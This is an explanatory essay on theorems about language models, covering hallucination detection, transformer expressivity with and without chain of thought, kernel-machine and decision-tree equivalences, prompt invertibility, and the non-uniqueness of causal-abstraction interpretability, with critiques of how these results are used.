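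Suppose a hotel has rooms numbered from 1 up, either to some unknown number or without end. A chatbot claims that there is a room for every positive whole number. The detector is given only real room numbers, possibly with repeats. If it keeps receiving only rooms 1 to 40, it must eventually flag the chatbot as hallucinating, or it would fail for a hotel with 40 rooms. If room 41 then appears, followed by enough repeats of rooms 1 to 41, the detector must flag the chatbot again for the same reason. In an infinite hotel, this can go on forever, so the detector never settles on the correct verdict that the chatbot is right.

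Now suppose the detector also receives false statements, labelled as false. If the hotel has 40 rooms, the examples will eventually show that room 41 doesn't exist. The chatbot's output includes the claim that it does, so the detector catches the error. If the hotel is infinite, no such example ever appears, and the detector can keep classifying the chatbot as reliable.

Karbasi and colleagues show that, with only true examples, hallucination detection is possible exactly when a program could work out from them which language is the real one. For most collections of languages, no program can. Adding labelled errors makes detection possible for every collection in their framework, because the errors remove the ambiguity about which language is real.

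The paper concludes that the result supports training with human feedback and that labelled errors are "fundamentally necessary" for detection. The theorem only partly supports this, because it assumes that every possible statement eventually appears with a correct label, whereas people can label only a small sample. There is also no way to tell when the detector has seen enough labels. If the chatbot's only false claim is about room 5,000, the detector will classify the chatbot as reliable until it sees the label for that claim.

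The negative half is also limited, because a detector can be useful without always being right. Karbasi and colleagues describe one method, SelfCheckGPT, which asks a model the same question repeatedly and looks for contradictions, since invented details tend to vary more than remembered facts. They leave open whether a detector could handle the easier task of determining whether a model's falsehoods exceed some chosen density.

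## What transformers can compute: two theorems used for opposite conclusions

Most theorems about hallucination concern facts that a model lacks, while others concern what a model can work out from the information it is given. One theorem shows that the networks behind today's language models are Turing complete, meaning that they can carry out any computation a program can. Another shows that the same kind of network almost certainly can't solve some fairly simple problems once the input is long enough. People use the first result to argue that language models can in principle do anything, and the second to argue that they cannot reason.

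Both theorems are about transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represent each token as a list of numbers. These lists go through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention combines information from different positions in the text, and then a small network processes each position separately. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. One run through the layers is called a pass. To write more than one token, the system chooses a token, adds it to the text, and runs another pass.

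### Many passes or one

Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, proved that for every Turing machine there is a transformer that simulates it. A Turing machine stores symbols on an endless tape and has a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, following a fixed table of rules. The transformer simulates one step of the machine per pass, and its output records the machine's current state and the symbol under the head. To find that symbol without keeping a copy of the tape, the transformer adds up the head's earlier moves to find the current cell, looks up the last time the head was there, and copies the symbol the machine wrote then.

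The network in this proof has only four layers, but it may run as many passes as the machine takes steps. Its internal numbers have unlimited precision because it has to tell more and more positions apart. Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that their transformers are no longer Turing complete if the precision is fixed.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer whose precision grows with the logarithm of the input length can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ in a single pass. That precision is about enough to number the positions (20 bits for a million tokens). A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve it at every input length. Each gate counts how many of its inputs are "yes" and compares the count with a fixed number. The number of gates can grow with the input length, but no faster than some fixed power of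 it.

Adding and multiplying whole numbers are both in TC⁰. But a transformer with a fixed number of layers can perform only a fixed number of operations in sequence, so it can't carry out a computation in which each of a thousand steps depends on the one before unless there is a shortcut. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that a single pass cannot solve every system of linear equations. Their conclusion assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that programs can solve in polynomial time. Most researchers believe this, but Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) list the question as open in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*.

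The two theorems don't contradict each other, because one allows the model any number of passes and the other allows only one. Merrill and Sabharwal state that their set-up excludes a model that reads its own earlier output. Precision matters less than the number of passes. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the single-pass limit to far higher precision than any practical model uses, while Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a recent proof that transformers with only logarithmic precision are Turing complete if they can write any number of intermediate steps.

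### Shuffling five cups

Suppose five different cups stand in a row, and someone reads out a long list of instructions for rearranging them. The task is to give the final order. There are 5! = 120 possible orders.

With two cups, this would be easy to do all at once, because the final order depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even. With more cups, the sequence of swaps matters. Swapping the first and second places and then the second and third turns ABC into BCA, but making the same swaps in reverse order gives CAB.

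Merging neighbouring shuffles in pairs can save time. A thousand shuffles become 500 combined ones, then 250, and after ten rounds only one is left. A million shuffles take twenty rounds. The number of rounds grows with the length of the list, but a network has a fixed number of layers.

Mathematicians know shortcuts for tracking three or four cups with a fixed number of layers, but they know of none for five. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that tracking five or more objects is NC¹-complete, which means that every problem in the class NC¹ can be converted into a shuffling problem of this kind. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length. If a single pass could track five cups at every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would therefore be the same class. Most researchers think they are different,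 though nobody has proved it.

The task becomes simple if the model is allowed to write down the order after each shuffle. A thousand shuffles then take a thousand steps, each of which depends only on the last written order and the next instruction. That leaves at most 120 × 120 = 14,400 cases to learn.

### How much the written steps add

Researchers call such intermediate steps a chain of thought. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed how a transformer's power depends on the number of steps it may write. If that number grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the steps add little. If it grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input once. The five cups are an automaton with 120 states. If the number of steps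 may grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

The proofs of what transformers can do assume a slightly modified design and an idealised form of attention that averages only the best-matching positions. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably infeasible in practice. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that even a transformer with constant precision can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can, if it writes T steps and its vectors get slightly longer as the text does.

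In the table, n is the length of the input.

| Result | Written steps | Precision | What transformers of this kind can compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | Unlimited | Unlimited | Everything a Turing machine can |
| Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) | None | Logarithmic | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) | About log n | Logarithmic | Only problems that need no more than logarithmic memory |
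| Same paper | Proportional to n | Logarithmic | At least every finite automaton, including the five cups |
| Same paper | Any fixed power of n | Logarithmic | Exactly the problems in P |
| *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers* | T | Constant | At least everything a circuit with T gates can |

### "Language models can in principle do anything"

A Turing-complete system still can't solve the halting problem, so the claim that transformers can compute anything can only mean anything computable. The claim also assumes that a real system has the unlimited resources used in the proofs.

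Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position* that many of these proofs describe a family of ever larger models, not any single model. These proofs let the precision or the context window (the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once) grow with the input, but both are fixed in a deployed model. In a 2020 proof discussed in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), for example, the network stores the machine's whole memory in the digits of its internal numbers, so a longer computation may need more digits.

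When a text is too long for the model's context window, other software selects the model's next input. Cui and colleagues show that what the whole system can compute depends heavily on how the software does this. If it keeps replacing old text with a short summary, the system has only a constant amount of working memory. If it moves the window along the text, adding each new token at the end and dropping one from the front, the memory is proportional to the length of the input. If the software can run Python programs, the system is Turing complete whatever the model does.

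*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves two results that contrast in a similar way. No single transformer with fixed precision can do arithmetic correctly on expressions of every length, however many steps it writes. On very long inputs, rounding blurs token positions and turns small attention weights into zero. But an agent that calls such transformers in a loop, with an external memory and a few simple tools, can simulate any Turing machine.

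These results don't mean that language models are weak. A laptop with fixed memory isn't Turing complete either, strictly speaking, and it is still useful. The results show that Hassabis's comparison of foundation models with Turing machines works best for a model with outside memory. They also leave open how a model would get the right weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Pérez and colleagues set the weights in their proof by hand.

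### "Language models cannot reason"

The TC⁰ theorem supports this reading only if a model has to do all its reasoning in one pass. It also applies only to long enough inputs, and Merrill and Sabharwal accept that a transformer may easily solve small cases of the same problems.

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, make a cruder argument from computing time. They estimate that a language model performs about N² × d operations on a prompt of N tokens, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. They argue that the model cannot correctly carry out a task that needs more operations than this. They state as a theorem that a language model, or an agent based on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate" if the prompt contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, where n is smaller than N. They add that such agents can't reliably check each other's work.

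The paper attracted little attention until Wired featured it in 2026. In *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, Landymore reported the paper's claim of a hard limit on what agents can do and noted that the paper had not been peer reviewed.

The proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that programs with more time can solve some problems that programs with less time cannot. The theorem does not show that the paper's examples are among those problems. One example is matrix multiplication. The standard method for two 100-by-100 matrices takes a million multiplications. But the prompt has to contain all 20,000 entries, so N² is at least 400 million, and by the paper's own measure a single pass performs more than enough operations. Another example is checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest. Sikka and Sikka count about 10¹⁷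 routes to compare, but a textbook method needs only around 400 million steps.

A larger problem is that the estimate covers only one pass, which produces one token. In a test by Sikka and Sikka, a small Llama model always used about 109 billion operations on a prompt of 17 tokens, or 6.4 billion per token. An answer of 10,000 tokens would therefore take at least another 64 trillion operations. The length of the prompt doesn't limit the total, because the total depends on how much the model writes.

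Sikka and Sikka give two reasons for doubting that models that reason at length before answering escape the limit. The first is that each step still has the same complexity. But a long computation can consist entirely of easy steps, as with the cups, and Merrill and Sabharwal proved that polynomially many steps are enough to solve every problem in P, including every problem a program can solve in n³ time.

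Their second reason is that models can't write enough reasoning tokens for many complex tasks. This is a fair point about some tasks. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which they mention, moving 20 discs takes more than a million moves, and a model that has to list them all will run out of tokens. But this limit depends on the task and the token budget, and does not follow from the theorem.

The argument is weakest for agents with tools. An agent can write a ten-line program for the Towers of Hanoi and have a computer run it, and the computer's operations don't count towards the model's. Sikka and Sikka write that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities", which is hard to reconcile with a theorem that includes agents. The argument still supports a useful warning against asking a model for an immediate answer to a question that takes a lot of computation. But the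 main claim about agents depends on the false assumption that an agent does all its work in one pass.

### Whether training finds the right weights

The theorems about what transformers can compute are about whether there are weights that compute a given function. They don't cover whether training finds those weights. If a trained transformer fails to compute a function, the failure alone doesn't show whether no such weights exist or training didn't find them.

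*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) reports training transformers and two newer types of network to track the order of five objects through a series of shuffles, restricted so that only 60 orders were possible. Longer sequences required more layers, as the theory predicts. But they also required more layers on a different puzzle with 60 states. TC⁰ circuits can solve that puzzle at every length, so the theorem can't explain the result. There may be a solution with a fixed number of layers that training doesn't easily find.

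*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) shows the gap even more clearly. Lee asked Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, for the order of five items after only two shuffles. The model was right 3 times out of 100 without visible reasoning and 96 times out of 100 when it wrote out its reasoning. A network could store the answers to all 14,400 combinations of two shuffles, so no theorem about long inputs explains the low score.

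Training on short sequences may also produce a method that fails on longer ones. The ability to handle sequences longer than those in training is called length generalisation. *Debugging code world models* (2026) uses shuffles of five items, written as code, to test models that predict what a program will do. It cites several earlier studies in which transformers trained successfully on short sequences but struggled as the sequences grew. According to Lee, one reason is that networks learn shortcuts that work only at the lengths they were trained on.

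Qiao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training a transformer with unlimited precision has zero probability of producing weights that do arithmetic correctly at every length. The proof uses the fact that changing one token in a very long input barely changes the output. Its only assumption about training is that it spreads probability smoothly over all possible weights, so that any single setting has probability zero. This is never strictly true on real computers, which can store only finitely many settings. The theorem also treats a network that is right up to a million digits and wrong on longer numbers as a failure.

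### Reliability over long tasks

Even a model that has learned the right step may not repeat it reliably. If each step has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong, and the model never notices its mistakes, it has a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly. To raise that to 99 per cent, the chance of error per step must be no more than about 1 in 100,000.

Lee also tested ten current models on five lists, each with 1,000 room swaps among five people, and told them not to run code or use tools. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol got every final room right on all five lists. Five other models solved at most one list. One list happened to end with everyone back in their original rooms, so a model could get it right by answering that nobody had moved. Nemotron-3-Ultra, one of those five models, used up its 32,768 output tokens on every list without answering.

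In the successful runs, the amount of reasoning grew roughly in proportion to the length of the list, much as the theory describes. Sonnet typically wrote about 3,100 reasoning tokens for 100 swaps, 9,000 for 300 and 27,700 for 1,000. These runs are strong evidence against the claim that language models cannot carry out long sequential computations. They are weaker evidence of reliability, because five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate of 55 per cent.

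Lee then had the models report only which two people swapped in each line, while a small program kept track of the rooms. All seven models tested both ways at this length solved all five lists, including four models that had solved none by reasoning alone. Sonnet's typical time fell from 136 seconds to 10. The work is a company's preprint, and the task is artificially simple, since a short program without any language model also solved every list. But the results show that the weaker models could read the individual swaps and failed at combining them.

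However, a program that keeps perfect track of the order can't correct a misreading. In another of Lee's tests, a very small model with a specially trained component read windows of 43,687 shuffles each. It made no mistakes in the first 299 windows. In a repeat with 299 new windows, it made one error, at shuffle 278 of one window, and every later order in that window was wrong.

Qiao and colleagues compared an agent with a single response from the same model on arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. The agent chose one operation at a time, calculated it and wrote the result back into memory. At 30 operations, it beat the single response by 18 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. On short expressions, it did no better and sometimes worse, because every extra call to the model is another chance to make a mistake.

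## Neural networks rewritten as kernel machines and decision trees

Other theorems start from a trained network and show that a model of a different type gives the same outputs. Some readers have drawn bold conclusions from two of these results. They take one to show that deep learning only memorises examples and matches new inputs to them, and the other to show that neural networks are not black boxes.

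### Predicting by comparison

A kernel machine makes predictions by comparing a new input x with stored examples x₁, x₂ and so on:

prediction = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + b

The kernel K measures how similar two inputs are. Each stored example moves the prediction away from the baseline b by its coefficient times its similarity to the new input. Suppose a program predicts rents from a baseline of 800 euros and two stored flats with coefficients of 200 and −100. If a new flat has a similarity of 0.9 to the first and 0.2 to the second, its predicted rent is 800 + (0.9 × 200) − (0.2 × 100) = 960 euros.

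Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, derived a similar formula for neural networks. Gradient descent is the standard training method, which repeatedly moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error. For any input x, the gradient ∇f(x) lists how much the output for x would change if each weight increased slightly. If two inputs have similar gradients, a step that raises the output for one also raises it for the other. Domingos adds up this overlap over the whole training run and calls the total the path kernel:

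K(x, x′) = ∫ ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′) dt

The proof is mostly bookkeeping. In each step, every training example pushes the weights in a direction that would reduce its own error. This changes the output for x by the strength of the push times the overlap between the two gradients. The sum of these changes over all examples and steps is the difference between the trained and the untrained network. In the limit of infinitely small steps,

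f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + b

where b is the untrained network's output for x, and each coefficient is the average push from one example, weighted by the overlap at each moment.

### Coefficients that depend on the new input

An ordinary kernel machine has fixed coefficients, but Domingos acknowledges that the coefficients in his version depend on the input x, as does the term b. Suppose a training example has a weight of 4 in the first half of training and 2 in the second. Its overlap with input A is 3 in the first half and 1 in the second, and its overlap with input B is 1 and then 3. The path kernel adds up the overlaps, so it is 4 for both inputs. But the example changes the output by 3 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 14 for A and by 1 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 10 for B. Dividing by the path kernel gives a coefficient of 3.5 for A and 2.5 for B.

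If the coefficients could vary freely with the input, any function could be written as a "kernel machine" by using one stored example, a kernel that always equals 1, and a₁ set to f(x), much as every policy maximises some reward function. In Domingos's theorem the training run determines the coefficients, so the theorem is informative, but mainly about how training changed the outputs. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find the coefficients' dependence on x difficult to interpret. They point out that the rate at which the network's output changes at each moment of training is exactly a kernel machine.

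The kernel also depends on the training run. People who use kernel machines usually choose the kernel in advance, whereas the path kernel exists only after training, and a different random initialization generally produces a different kernel. So the kernel can contain much of what the network has learned.

### Does deep learning only memorise and match?

Domingos describes the kernel machine as a method that "simply memorizes the data" and uses it directly for prediction. It doesn't follow that networks do the same, because a weighted sum over examples need not preserve the individual examples. An average is a weighted sum, and someone who knows only the average height of 1,000 people has not memorised anybody's height. Domingos also notes that a network's storage does not grow with the number of training examples, because the weights superimpose them all. Networks can memorise individual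 passages, but researchers have to test a network to establish that it has done so.

He also uses the theorem to explain why networks often fail on inputs far from their training data, as kernel methods tend to do. But whether a kernel method fails on such inputs depends on its kernel. For example, suppose a model predicts y = wx, with a single weight w that starts at 0. After training on one example, x = 1 and y = 2, it has w = 2 and correctly doubles every number. It is also an ordinary kernel machine with one stored example, a coefficient of 2 and the kernel K(x, x′) = x × x′. For an input of 50, it predicts 2 × 50 × 1 = 100, although 50 is far from its only training input.

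Courtois and colleagues found both kinds of behaviour in larger networks. One task was to go along a row of 128 cells, some of them marked, and report at each cell whether the number of marks so far was odd or even. They trained a small network, whose layout suited the task, on 10,000 rows with 10 marks each. On 100,000 rows with 20 marks each, its error was about 10⁻⁷, so it had learned the rule. Slightly enlarging one of its filters stopped it from learning. A different network learned to fill in the outlines of shapes with almost 100 per cent accuracy, but failed on an outline unlike those in its training data. A formula that has the same form for every network cannot explain these differences by itself.

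Domingos argues that the theorem casts doubt on the common view that deep networks discover new representations of data. In his account, they rely on predefined features, namely the gradients of a function whose form the designer chose. But those gradients also depend on the weights, which change during training. Calling the features predefined therefore ignores the learning that may have taken place through changes in the gradients.

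### A kernel that stays fixed

The comparison with ordinary kernel machines is much closer for infinitely wide networks. In *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved that, as the layers of a simple type of network become infinitely wide, the overlap of gradients at a single moment of training converges to a fixed kernel. According to *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019), this limit depends only on the number of layers and holds throughout a training run of bounded length. Roughly, the kernel stays fixed because training spreads the change over so many weights that each one hardly moves.

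This approximation is useful to mathematicians because training a kernel machine with a fixed kernel is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) describes how researchers use the approximation to study how very wide networks train and how well they generalise.

A network whose kernel never changes cannot learn which inputs to treat as similar. Suppose the correct label for a photograph depends only on a small mark in one corner. An ordinary network can adjust its early layers to respond to the mark, so that two photographs with the same mark become similar. A kernel fixed in advance still compares whole photographs and may need far more examples. This limitation probably matters in practice. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues,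 2023) attributes the decline of kernel methods since the early 2000s to networks' ability to learn features that work better on complex data than any known hand-crafted kernel.

### An exact version for real training runs

Bell and colleagues remove the need for both infinitely small steps and infinite width. They save the weights at every training step, then track the new input's gradient along a straight line from each set of weights to the next, while keeping the training examples' gradients fixed. The resulting formula gives exactly the trained network's outputs, provided the untrained network gives the same output for every input. They ensure this by initially setting the last layer's weights to zero.

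In general, the formula is a sum of many kernel machines, one for each training step. It reduces to a single kernel machine if the derivative of the loss (the measure of error) stays constant during training. This holds for the standard classifier loss if the network's outputs are the logarithms of its probabilities. The coefficients then depend only on the correct labels, not on the new input. But nearly all of the information the network uses is then in the kernel, which still depends on the training run.

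Experiments by Bell and colleagues also count against the idea that networks predict by matching new inputs to training examples. In a small test with three clusters of points, an example's kernel value was not proportional to its distance from the new input. Most training examples' contributions reflected an overall change in the network's internal representation. Bell and colleagues take this as support for the view that training mainly fits a transformation of the input space, after which classification is a trivial calculation. This is close to the representation learning that Domingos doubted, although the networks tested were tiny.

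The main benefit of the kernel form is that it splits a prediction into contributions from individual training examples, which could help a developer trace an odd answer to its source. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) takes up the kernel form for this reason. However, removing an example would also change the training path and therefore the kernel, so an example's contribution is not how much the answer would change without it. The method also requires a lot of storage. For a network with a billion weights of two bytes each, saving the weights at 100,000 steps would take 200 terabytes.

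### A tree with 10³⁰ leaves

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input, and the leaf where the tests end gives the output. In *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, Aytekin (2022) showed how to turn any network with piecewise linear units, such as ReLUs, into a tree with identical outputs. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) contains a formal proof for feedforward ReLU networks.

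The conversion uses the on-off patterns that also matter for verification. Each question asks whether a particular ReLU is on, each path through the tree is one pattern, and each leaf contains the linear formula for that pattern. For example, suppose a network has one input x and two ReLUs, which receive x − 1 and 3 − x, and its output is the sum of the two. The tree first asks whether x is above 1 and then whether it is below 3:

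| x above 1? | x below 3? | Output |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 3 − x |
| Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Yes | No | x − 1 |
| No | No | Impossible |

Aytekin concludes that neural networks are "interpretable by design" and that the black-box view of them is obsolete. This assumes that people can understand a tree regardless of its size or the tests at its nodes. With three ReLUs the tree has at most 8 leaves, but with 100 it can have as many as 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

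Many patterns may be impossible, like the one in the last row of the table. Aytekin removed the paths for such patterns from the tree of a toy network, which cut it from 16 leaves to 5. A single layer of 100 ReLUs with two inputs allows at most 5,051 patterns, by the same count that gave at most 529 pieces for Agarwal's 32 ReLUs. But with 100 inputs or more, all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns can occur. Aytekin concedes that even a tree with 2⁶⁴ branches would be intractable.

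A single path can be hard to read as well. In a typical decision tree, each question concerns one feature, such as whether a patient is over 60. In a tree converted from a network, each question is whether a weighted sum of all the inputs exceeds some number. For a 784-pixel picture and a network with 100 ReLUs, one path involves up to 78,400 weights, and the tree doesn't show what any of the sums represent. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025), which presents a faster exact conversion, describes the resulting trees as "possibly too complex to understand".

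The exact result also does not cover most language models. They usually use smooth units, which are not made up of finitely many linear pieces, and their attention mechanism multiplies quantities that both depend on the input.

Like MergeSort and InsertionSort, a network and a decision tree can produce the same outputs but need different resources. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, proved an equivalence between decision trees and a special type of network, and showed that M neurons are enough to represent a tree with 2^M leaves. Thirty neurons can represent a tree with about a billion leaves because all its branches share the same weights. The two forms also differ in how easy they are to learn. Lee and Jaakkola trained the network form with standard deep-learning tools, and it did better than other methods for training trees of this kind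 on tasks such as predicting molecular properties.

The conversion is most useful for small networks and for single decisions. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) uses it to turn trained policies into equivalent trees, and *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) applies a similar idea to controllers. For one input, a program only has to follow one path through the tree to find the exact linear formula the network applies. Monke and colleagues use these formulas to measure how much each input feature matters. Where they knew the right answer, their method found it and popular methods such as LIME and SHAP did not, though they caution that "importance" has more than one reasonable meaning.

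A leaf's formula can also mislead someone who applies it to inputs outside that leaf. In the small network above, the formula for the leaf containing x = 2 is a constant, but moving x from 2 to 5 doubles the output.

### Different prompts, different internal states

A function is injective if it never gives the same output for two different inputs. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that transformers of the usual type "almost surely" have this property. The output in their theorem is a list of numbers rather than text. The model produces this list in its last layer, at the last position of the prompt, and computes its next token from it.

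"Almost surely" means with probability 1 over the random starting weights. For any two prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the distance between the prompts' final states as a function of the weights. This function is so smooth that it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, just as a line on a sheet of paper has no area. At least one choice of weights separates the two prompts, so the function is not zero everywhere, and random weights have probability 0 of landing in that set. They also prove that any finite number of ordinary training steps has probability 0 of moving the weights into it. Someone could still build an exception by hand, for example by giving two tokens identical starting numbers.

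The proof assumes numbers with unlimited precision. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a final state of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits. There are 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 4,000 tokens but only about 10¹⁹⁷²⁸ possible states, so some prompts must share a state. These collisions may never matter in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about five billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found no collisions. They also found none in models with heavily rounded weights.

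Nikolaou and colleagues also built a program, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt from the internal states. It tries tokens until one reproduces the state at the first position, then does the same for each later position in turn. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most a million tries. SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts from the small model GPT-2 exactly, but it needs the states at every position. The theorem implies that the final state alone is enough in principle, but they leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

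None of this allows someone to recover a prompt from the model's answer. "What is 2 + 2?" and "What is 3 + 1?" have different internal states but can both lead to the answer "4", in which case no one can tell from the answer alone which question the user asked. Nikolaou and colleagues note that existing methods for guessing prompts from generated text are only approximate. The word "invertible" can also confuse readers because it has more than one sense. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that transformers are not invertible in the strict sense, which allows arbitrary numbers as inputs, but are invertible if the inputs are restricted to actual language.

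The result has a clear use in data protection, because a company that stores the internal states for every position of a prompt is in effect storing the user's text. It also lets researchers who study the inside of networks be fairly confident that a fact about the prompt is present in the final state in some form, even if they can't find it. But it may be present only in the way that an encrypted letter contains its text, and the network may never use it. Finding out which algorithm a network applies to its prompt is a separate problem, especially if several algorithms fit the same network.

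## Mapping algorithms onto networks: does non-uniqueness defeat interpretability?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a trained network follows and which parts carry out each step. They might claim, for example, that a language model adds two-digit numbers as children do at school, by adding the last digits and carrying a one if the result is above 9. Correct sums don't prove this, because other algorithms give the same sums. Converting the network into a decision tree doesn't help either, since the tree only has to match the network's outputs.

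Researchers test claims about which algorithm a network implements by interfering with the network while it runs. Recent work shows that many incompatible claims can pass this test, and under some conditions every claim can. Some people conclude that interpretability explains nothing.

### Swapping one step of a calculation

Under the usual test, which comes from a theory called causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if the two respond the same way when someone changes an intermediate step. For 46 + 37, the school method of addition carries a one and gets 83. For 21 + 14, it carries a zero and gets 35. If someone replaces the one carried in the first sum with the zero from the second, the method gives 73.

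Researchers then try the same swap in the network. They run the network on both sums, replace the part of its internal state that is supposed to hold the carry in the first run with the same part from the second, and check whether the network now answers 73. The share of swaps that produce the predicted answer is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

Networks usually spread a quantity over many units, each of which also helps to store other quantities. So researchers translate the internal state into a new list of numbers, make the swap there, and translate the result back. This reversible translation is called an alignment map. The most common type is a rotation, in which every new number is a weighted sum of the old ones. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the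 same relation (both pairs matching, or both differing). The natural algorithm first compares the objects within each pair. Researchers couldn't find this algorithm in any grouping of individual units, but they found it after a rotation.

### A ticket machine that never adds

A translation can also perform calculations that the system doesn't. Suppose a ticket machine accepts a 1-euro coin, a 2-euro coin and a 5-euro note, at most one of each, and displays the total. Each of the eight possible deposits puts the machine into a different internal state, and it looks up the total for that state rather than calculating it. The states are labelled with arbitrary letters.

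| State | Deposit | Display | Translation 1: coin total, note | Translation 2: 1-euro coin, everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | nothing | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| B | 1 and 2 | 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |
| T | 5 | 5 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| F | 1 and 5 | 6 | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |
| K | 2 and 5 | 7 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |
| A | 1, 2 and 5 | 8 | 3, 5 | 1, 7 |

Someone claims that the machine adds up the coins first and then adds the note. To test this, we start from state B and swap in the coin total from state F, which is 1. Under the first translation, (3, 0) becomes (1, 0), which translates back to state D. The machine displays 1 in that state, as it should if the claim is true. All 64 pairs of states pass this test.

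Someone else claims that the machine adds the 2-euro coin to the note first and the 1-euro coin last. This claim also passes all 64 tests with the second translation. But the machine does neither addition. The person who wrote the translation added 1 and 2 to get the 3 in row B. Similarly, any reward function can fit a person's behaviour if the planner is chosen to suit it. If the machine later accepts 10-euro notes too, neither translation will cover the new states until someone does more sums.

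### Any algorithm, any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this works very generally. If the alignment map may be arbitrarily complex, every algorithm for a task maps perfectly onto every network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs lead to different internal states in every layer.
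- In every layer, each possible output has some internal state that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one unit left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the second assumption holds for transformers with probability 1. It means that the internal state determines the input, so a complex enough translation can calculate any step of any algorithm from that state. The third assumption means that, after a swap, some state leads to the output that the algorithm predicts, and the translation can send the altered numbers to that state. Such a map requires perfect information about the network, and Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting.

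The paper also tested whether such maps can be learned in practice, using Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear and then picks one of them. With a reversible neural network as the alignment map, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent, even for language models whose weights were still random. On the task with pairs of objects, the most complex map achieved over 80 per cent with a small random network.

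The theorem doesn't imply these results, because a random network can't solve the task, which violates the last assumption. The most likely explanation is that the map learned the task itself. Sutter and colleagues trained it on the algorithm's answers after each swap, and a random network still passes on information about the names.

Powerful maps also hid real differences between layers. With rotations, the comparisons between objects were much harder to find in the trained network's third layer than in earlier ones, and this difference disappeared with the more complex map. But one algorithm, which copies the first object and then does everything else in one step, stayed at about 50 per cent with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small for it. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but finding one can still be hard.

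### Counting the explanations of a small network

Non-uniqueness doesn't require such powerful maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on logical functions such as XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1, checks whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either is true.

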